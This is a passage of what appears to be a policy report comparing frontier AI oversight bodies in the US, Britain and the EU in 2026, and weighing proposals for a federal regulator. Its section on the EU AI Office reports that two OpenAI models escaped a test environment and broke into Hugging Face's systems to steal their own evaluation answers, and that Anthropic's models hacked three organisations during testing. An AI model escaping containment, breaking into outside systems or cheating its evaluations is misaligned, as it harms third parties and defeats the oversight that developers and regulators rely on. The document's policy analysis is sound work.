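The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Its claim about agencies is harder to judge, because a federal agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject.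 No existing statute was written with frontier AI in mind, and it is unclear whether any gives an agency that authority.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also write existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

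If Congress passed such a three-year block in early 2027 and it covered frontier safety, New York's office would lose its role within months of opening. Audits in Illinois would not begin until 2030, the year California's legislators first had in mind for audits.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both OES and the New York office can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. Congress could therefore easily replace state reporting with an equivalent federal requirement. If it preempted the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, companies would be free to decide what to tell the government, as they were before 2026.

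The midterm elections of November 2026 made an early end to state laws less likely. Athena Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork to continue, though the new Congress could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day that California's first summary of incidents is due.

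## Specialist AI bodies already at work in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The state offices in California, New York and Illinois will read what developers send them, but none has staff equipped to test a frontier model. Three specialist units do this kind of testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The three differ most in their legal powers.

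| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models |
| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can fine a developer | No | No | Yes |
| Can order a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

### Three names in three years

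President Biden's administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The next year it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make test results public or include every frontier developer. The institute also set up a taskforce on national security risks with experts from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, among others.

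The institute lost its political backing before it was two years old. President Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. A month later, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in mass firings of probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so a new body is unusually exposed to such cuts.

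In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's AI Safety Institute CAISI. It was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It has since been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing.

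The technical work survived all this fairly well. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, and its small staff is reputed to be among the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

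CAISI's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes this to Burns's ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only weeks earlier, then also became acting head of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

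Its budget is also small, at about $15 million for 2026. Congress's regular appropriations provide $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Bills in Congress would give it more money and a basis in statute. For now, no law sets out its duties, so the administration can change them at any time.

### Findings that nobody outside can read

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

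Some of CAISI's work is still public. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps someone do harm, and has posted an item about GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The restriction therefore seems to affect mainly what CAISI finds in American companies' models. Those are the models most American customers and state regulators would want to know about, and OpenAI and Anthropic have the least reason to publish unflattering results about them.

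In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the story, calls the unit "tiny". Critics fear that CAISI will soften its warnings about cyberattacks and bioweapons to suit the technology industry, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026). There is no public evidence that it has, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders could not tell if it did, and staff would have to risk their jobs to tell anyone.

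### The June 2026 order, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. It covers only one kind of danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the agencies 60 days to work out the details. Combined with what reporters have learned about the result, the process works roughly like this:

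1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
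4. Officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in high-security storage with detailed logs of who has opened it.
5. The developer and the government choose which trusted partners get the model early, so that they can fix their own systems first.
6. The developer releases the model when it wants to. The order gives nobody the power to refuse.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August and went through it with companies in private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two terms. A developer therefore cannot tell from the rules whether its model is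 covered and has to ask.

Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, creates a large gap. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open model Kimi K3 in July, and developers ranked it above OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in a blind coding comparison. The White House cannot make a Chinese company submit a model for review, though CAISI can test such models after release. An American company could also avoid the process by making its model open, which would be the more dangerous choice if the model is good at hacking.

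Officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect hospitals and banks from models that criminals will soon be able to use. It does nothing about models that are dangerous while their developers are still testing them, as several were in July.

CAISI's place in the process is unclear. The order does not name it, but puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and has them consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Some officials thought this gave a new group the work that CAISI already did, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gizmodo. CAISI is also missing from the list for "Gold Eagle", the White House clearinghouse for coordinating repairs to software flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director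 Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. However, Transformer cites reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. The CRS found that the order leaves the technical roles and the funding unsettled, since it relies on money the agencies already have.

One argument for the arrangement is that the NSA knows more about hacking than CAISI does and can keep a classified benchmark secret. That is probably right for cyberattacks, but CAISI's work has been broader, and the order gives no one the job of checking whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its developer.

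### Who decided about Fable and Mythos

Events that summer suggested that developers did not fully control the release of their models, although the order leaves that decision to them. When Anthropic widened access to its Mythos and Fable models in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

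CAISI had little to do with these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and that Wiles helped reopen talks with the company.

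Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that a formal regulator, like the one for drugs, at least has to give reasons, hear objections and allow an appeal. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation. It said officials had already tested the model with it and assured the company it was safe, and the government then justified the controls with spoken evidence and no published assessment.

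The dates do not fit Londoño's claim that the evaluation process in the June order was to blame, because the agencies had until 1 August to write the framework and Fable was back by mid-July. The Commerce Department used export law, which it would have had without any order. The order's provision against mandatory licensing only limits how people may read that one section and leaves every other legal power alone. So a company can refuse the voluntary review, but it has good reason to think the government could still stop its model another way.

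This is the worst part of the American arrangement for companies, and it is not good for the public either. If Mythos really was too dangerous to release, the government acted in time, but nobody has explained what the danger was or what changed. If it wasn't, businesses around the world lost a tool for weeks because of a mistake. CAISI had the staff to write an assessment that could have settled the question, but by then it was no longer allowed to publish one.

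The officials involved also keep changing. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross as national cyber director, the official the NSA must consult about the threshold (DiMolfetta (2026), *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). While the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation, the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, is doing that job as well as overseeing intelligence and AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026).

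CAISI's vulnerability has more to do with its lack of a statute than with its place inside a department. Because it exists only as long as the administration wants it, a president who dislikes its leader can remove them in four days, and a press officer can take its agreements offline. Congress could set the unit's duties, publication rights and budget in law without moving it. Britain's institute has no statute either, but it has faced much less disruption.

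### Britain's institute and its find rate

Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, soon after the Paris summit at which US Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety." The institute did not suffer cuts like those in the United States. Its budget is "almost six times" that of CAISI, or a little under $90 million a year if CAISI has $15 million. With just over three times the staff, it has nearly twice as much money per person, which matters because its engineers could work for the companies they are testing.

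The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or delay a launch. Developers give it access voluntarily, and its testers look for ways to get past a model's safeguards. They report any they find to the company, which can fix them before release.

The best public evidence that this works is in model cards or system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to describe the tests and their results. Transformer compared two from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Each lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, although both companies are American and CAISI also has agreements with them.

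These counts are an imperfect way to compare the two bodies, because they depend on how long each team had and what it was asked to look for. CAISI may also have found flaws in the 2026 models that the companies left out, either by choice or because the details were classified. It has found flaws before. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer, and credited British testers with more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse. Still, the British testers were credited with more in both years, as one would expect from the difference in money and staff.

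The institute's influence inside the British government is harder to measure but seems real. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and regulators with legal powers that it lacks use its findings in their work. In the United States, neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has to listen to CAISI, and the White House mostly did not listen to it in June 2026.

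Testers who have expertise but no authority can work well with a company that shares their aims. A developer wants to know about a hole in its safeguards before criminals find it, and fixing one usually costs little. The arrangement is harder to rely on when testers find that a model should be delayed by six months or not released at all. No developer is known to have cancelled a launch because the institute objected. The institute may never have had to object, or it may have objected privately and the company went ahead.

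Britain's position also depends on decisions made in the United States, because most of the developers it tests are American. It is unclear whether any foreign government can be a "trusted partner" under the White House framework. The export controls on Mythos and Fable applied to foreign nationals in general, so without an exception they would have barred British government testers too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that since these are American labs, the American government should be able to do what the British institute does.

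### Europe's powers on paper

Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel developers to act. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code and can therefore expect more questions from the Office.

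For the first year the Office could only make requests, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. That date had been in some doubt since November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The package delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, but left the date for general-purpose models unchanged. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

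The powers increase in steps, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

- Under Article 91 the Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, if the information is not enough or an expert panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
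- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

California's DMV lacked this kind of graduated enforcement until 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to those refusals as to other violations. The difference matters because a company with a serious problem to hide might choose to pay a 1% fine.

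California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, far below the fines the European Union can threaten. The credibility of that threat depends on the people who would have to build a case.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In May, five members of the European Parliament from across its political groups had warned the Commission that the Office lacked the resources for its tasks. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus gives the Office more to do, including supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

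The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that it added an enforcement team to the Office days before the start date. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and it has opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The whistleblower channel may help more than several extra analysts would, since in the Cruise case more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before any regulator had a briefing.

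Being part of the Commission helps the Office in some ways. The Commission's lawyers have decades of experience fining large American companies under competition law. The Commission also enforces the AI rules on general-purpose models by itself, whereas the EU's privacy law depends on national authorities, some of them slow and short of staff. But the Commission also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry, which in effect gives it a dual mandate. Abate's job covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing. So far the conflict is mild, because most of the companies the Office will investigate are American and the Commission has few leading European AI companies to protect.

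Mythos allows a rough comparison of the units. British testers had examined it closely enough to find several vulnerabilities. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to it in the months before August, when they had no legal power to demand it and apparently lacked the British testers' relationship with Anthropic. The Office's new right of access would let it examine such a model next time, but would not give its staff the practice that the British testers have had since 2023.

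### What the Office has done since August

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, says the Office had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the Commission did not name the companies that received them.

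Three weeks is quick for a regulator. However, Virkkunen also said the Office had not written to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Dialogue is a weaker tool because a developer risks a fine for giving an incomplete answer to a formal request, but may not for leaving something out of a friendly meeting. Cruise's video call with the DMV shows how badly such a meeting can go, even if nobody intends to mislead.

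In July, just before the powers began, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that officials had learned of the OpenAI case "from a corporate blog."

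The Act already required developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. It is debatable whether a break-in that injured nobody and caused limited damage counts as serious, and in July the Office could not have fined a developer for failing to report it.

By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market. OpenAI's Sol, one of the two models that escaped, was its flagship, so the Commission has a reasonable argument that the duty to manage its risks also applies during lab testing. The Act would be much harder to apply to a model that no customer has ever used, even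 though such a model could do the same damage.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer so far, which is unremarkable after four months. When the EU's rules for the largest online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still took the rules more seriously once the Commission showed that it would ask questions and publish its findings. The AI Office has asked questions but has not yet published any findings about a model.

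## Proposals for a federal frontier AI regulator, and the case for existing agencies

The United States has no body with the legal powers of the European Union's AI Office. In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to create one, while others argued that the country did not need one. Congress could turn CAISI into a regulator, let the industry fund a body like the one that supervises stockbrokers, require a license for frontier models, or leave AI to the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance and transport.

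### Moving CAISI out of the standards institute

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft included a three-year block on state AI laws and a detailed plan for a federal regulator.

CAISI would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes standards but does not enforce them, and gain the power to write binding rules. The draft authorized $100 million a year for it, nearly seven times its 2026 budget and slightly more than the British institute's. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

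Under the system Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something*, frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as they do in California. Private firms called independent verification organisations would regularly evaluate whether each developer's precautions were adequate. CAISI would license these verifiers, write rules on their conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for their assessments, and it could revoke their licenses.

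Licensing is the main improvement on Illinois's approach, under which developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks. Bullock notes that xAI can satisfy California's law with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

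The draft was weaker on enforcement. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen to a developer that let the verifier in and then ignored its advice. Bullock also doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the work a priority. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it harmful overall.

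### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill developed from the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write most of the rules. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

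The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need assessments by a licensed verifier. California's test uses only revenue, so it can miss a company that spends billions before it sells much.

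The bill would also close the biggest gap in California's law by treating the theft of a model's weights, or losing control of a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

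It is less clear how a verifier would apply the bill's standard. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The verifier would have to weigh the chance of, say, an engineered epidemic against future medical advances and business savings. The developer will have plenty of evidence of the benefits, but nobody has good estimates of the epidemic risk.

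The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress, like California's Legislature, would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give the government a lawful way to do what it did to Anthropic's models in June with export controls. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

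Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the bill better than the draft but still in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

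### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. Most firms must join it before they can sell securities to the public, and their fees pay its examiners. It writes rules and can fine or expel members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Industry-funded bodies like FINRA that write and enforce rules under government supervision are called self-regulatory organisations.

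Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes the plan. Companies would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process was shown to work, participation would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, so the plan could end up close to licensing.

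Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and independent technical experts would review the models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the idea, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. The report covered the administration's own version, a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan in July, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

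The SEC is an odd choice. It mainly makes companies tell investors the truth, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public in November, but a stock listing does not give the SEC expertise in pathogens.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board examined why its staff had missed the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Staff had received warnings about Stanford years earlier, but some doubted that they had authority over the certificates of deposit he was selling from an offshore bank. The SEC, the government supervisor, had missed both frauds too. San Francisco had a similar problem when it sent its fire department's evidence about robotaxis to a commission that regarded street safety as another agency's job.

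FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could lose one without much harm, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on a handful. Nguyen and colleagues compare this dependence to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, but the public members' interests can shift over time.

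Nguyen formerly worked as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi as an AI adviser at the standards institute. With Duffy, they recommend dividing the work according to who pays for it:

1. Neutral money, with none from AI companies, would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
2. Industry would pay for shared testing tools.
3. Institutions with a public purpose would run the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could provide security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology could look after civil rights.

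Companies would commit several years of money and model access together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally, which the June 2026 order on voluntary testing does not cover in practice. The three also want agreement in advance on which findings go to the public, which go only to the company and which stay classified. Such a rule might have prevented the silence about CAISI's findings on American models.

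Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, is more sceptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The courts may partly agree. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that tried to block a release could also have to wait for government review. Its government supervisor would then need its own experts to judge the dispute quickly, even if industry funded the private body.

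### What the companies signed instead

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September 2026 Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is two pages long and commits companies to four layers of control:

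1. Monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into outside systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes the problems.

This covers lab testing, where the July break-ins happened, while the June order focuses on models nearly ready for release. But the accord has no equivalent of the SEC. Nobody licenses the auditors, and no agency receives their reports.

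House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of "consequences" for companies that fell short, while Trump wanted "tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The commitments are only "morally binding" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Unlike a stockbroker who ignores FINRA and can lose the right to work, an AI company that ignores the accord loses only some credibility. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

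### A license before release

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create a new agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a similar independent licensing body that September. Developers would have had to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents to keep a license, and the body could have audited them. The senators' outline did not include the body's cost or a source of funding.

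Two years later the senators chose an existing department instead. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), their September 2025 bill, which Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored, would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems and would bar developers from deploying a covered system without taking part. Hawley was still promoting the bill in June 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

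The Energy Department is a sensible host in some ways, because its national laboratories have supercomputers and weapons scientists with security clearances. But in November 2025 Trump ordered it to build a national AI platform for scientific research, so it would be reviewing the industry's models while using AI to further its own work.

Bullock reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos, administration officials were also considering a licensing system like the one for new drugs. In the autumn, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

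The disagreement over licensing is mainly about who has to prove what. A license requires the company to show that its model is safe enough before anyone uses it, while an emergency order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, perhaps after people have already downloaded it. That favors licensing for models that nobody can recall. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and that a model's certificate soon goes out of date. Without a reliable test, a licensing agency would have to guess, and companies and the public would have good reason to distrust its decisions.

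### Leaving AI to the agencies that know each field

In legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in the fields they know, alongside industry-led standards. Bessent's plan does not strictly contradict this, since a FINRA-style organisation is private. Giving CAISI broad rulemaking power would be much harder to reconcile with the recommendations.

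Agencies in several fields already have relevant experience. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks to validate the mathematical models they rely on. These agencies know how to recognize harm in a hospital or a bank, and a general AI regulator would have to acquire that knowledge or hire their staff. California's motor vehicle department likewise had experience in its field when it acted against Tesla's advertising.

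Relying on existing agencies works well for AI products but not for the models they are built on. A diagnostic tool built on a frontier model falls under the drug regulator, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that breaks out of a test environment while still in the lab. Britain had the same difficulty. In March 2023 its government decided to rely on existing regulators instead of creating an AI regulator, and by that November it had also set up a new institute to test frontier models.

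| Design | Where it would sit | Who would pay | What it could forbid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, moved out of NIST | Congress, up to $100 million a year | Verifying without a license; refusing verifiers access to records | Never introduced in this form; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Congress for the regulator; developers for their yearly audits | Developing or deploying a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee when last reported |
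| FINRA-style body | Private organisation; under the SEC in the administration's version | Industry in Hassabis's plan; undecided in the administration's | Eventually, deploying a model that skipped review | Draft order stalled |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Congress | Deploying a model that skipped review | Not passed |
| Sector agencies | Existing agencies | Existing budgets | Unsafe uses in each sector | Current practice |

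### What a separate regulator would add

Supporters of a new body argue that very few people can test a frontier model, so the government should put them in one place. The best evidence for this is that the British institute has been credited with finding more flaws. But the institute is part of a ministry, so its results support funding these experts and bringing them together, and are little evidence about whether it would do better as a separate organisation.

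Pay is a stronger argument for a new body. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, far below what AI companies offer experienced researchers. A private body like FINRA can set its own salaries. But Congress can also raise pay at an existing agency, as it did for the SEC in 2002, so higher pay does not require a new one. Nguyen and colleagues would add stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in return for public service, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards an AI company.

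A single regulator could also give developers one answer. Under the June order, a developer may deal with the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and White House staff. Anthropic says one part of the government cleared its model in June before another blocked it. A new regulator would prevent such conflicts only if Congress also stopped other agencies from overruling it. Some overlap is still worth keeping, as the federal role in the Cruise case showed.

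Freeman and Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that Congress commonly gives several agencies authority over the same problem, and that this is often unavoidable. They say that making agencies coordinate, through formal agreements, duties to consult and joint rules, is usually more practical than merging them. For frontier AI, a law could require Commerce to consult CAISI before blocking a model, and to publish CAISI's advice with its reasons. That would have improved the handling of Mythos and Fable without a new regulator.

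### Delay, capture and political control

Some new agencies have opened in a year or less, though opponents warn that a new AI body would take years to set up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started work three months after President Ford signed the law that created it, because its staff moved over from an existing agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open, but could not use all its powers until it had a director six months later. Moving CAISI's staff to a new home could also be quick. Writing rules takes much longer, but an existing agency with new powers would face the same delay. California's DMV, for example, took two years to write its first rules for testing self-driving cars.

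The worry about capture is better founded. A regulator with only five or six firms to oversee would depend on them for access, and if they also funded it, any of them could threaten its budget. The wide support for Hassabis's plan may mean that rival companies all want a fair referee, or that they all expect a 30-day review to burden them less than it would a smaller competitor. Existing agencies also hear from other industries, though that can leave them too busy to notice a few unusual companies.

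A licensing agency could worsen political control over AI releases, because a president who controlled it could punish a company that had criticized the government. Making the agency independent by statute offers only limited protection. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop most of their work, even though the bureau has its own funding from the Federal Reserve. That June, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the president had given no cause.

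The reply is that presidents already have this power over AI, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A law that listed the grounds for blocking a model, required written findings and allowed a fast court appeal would leave presidents less freedom than they have now.

### Nuclear power after 1974

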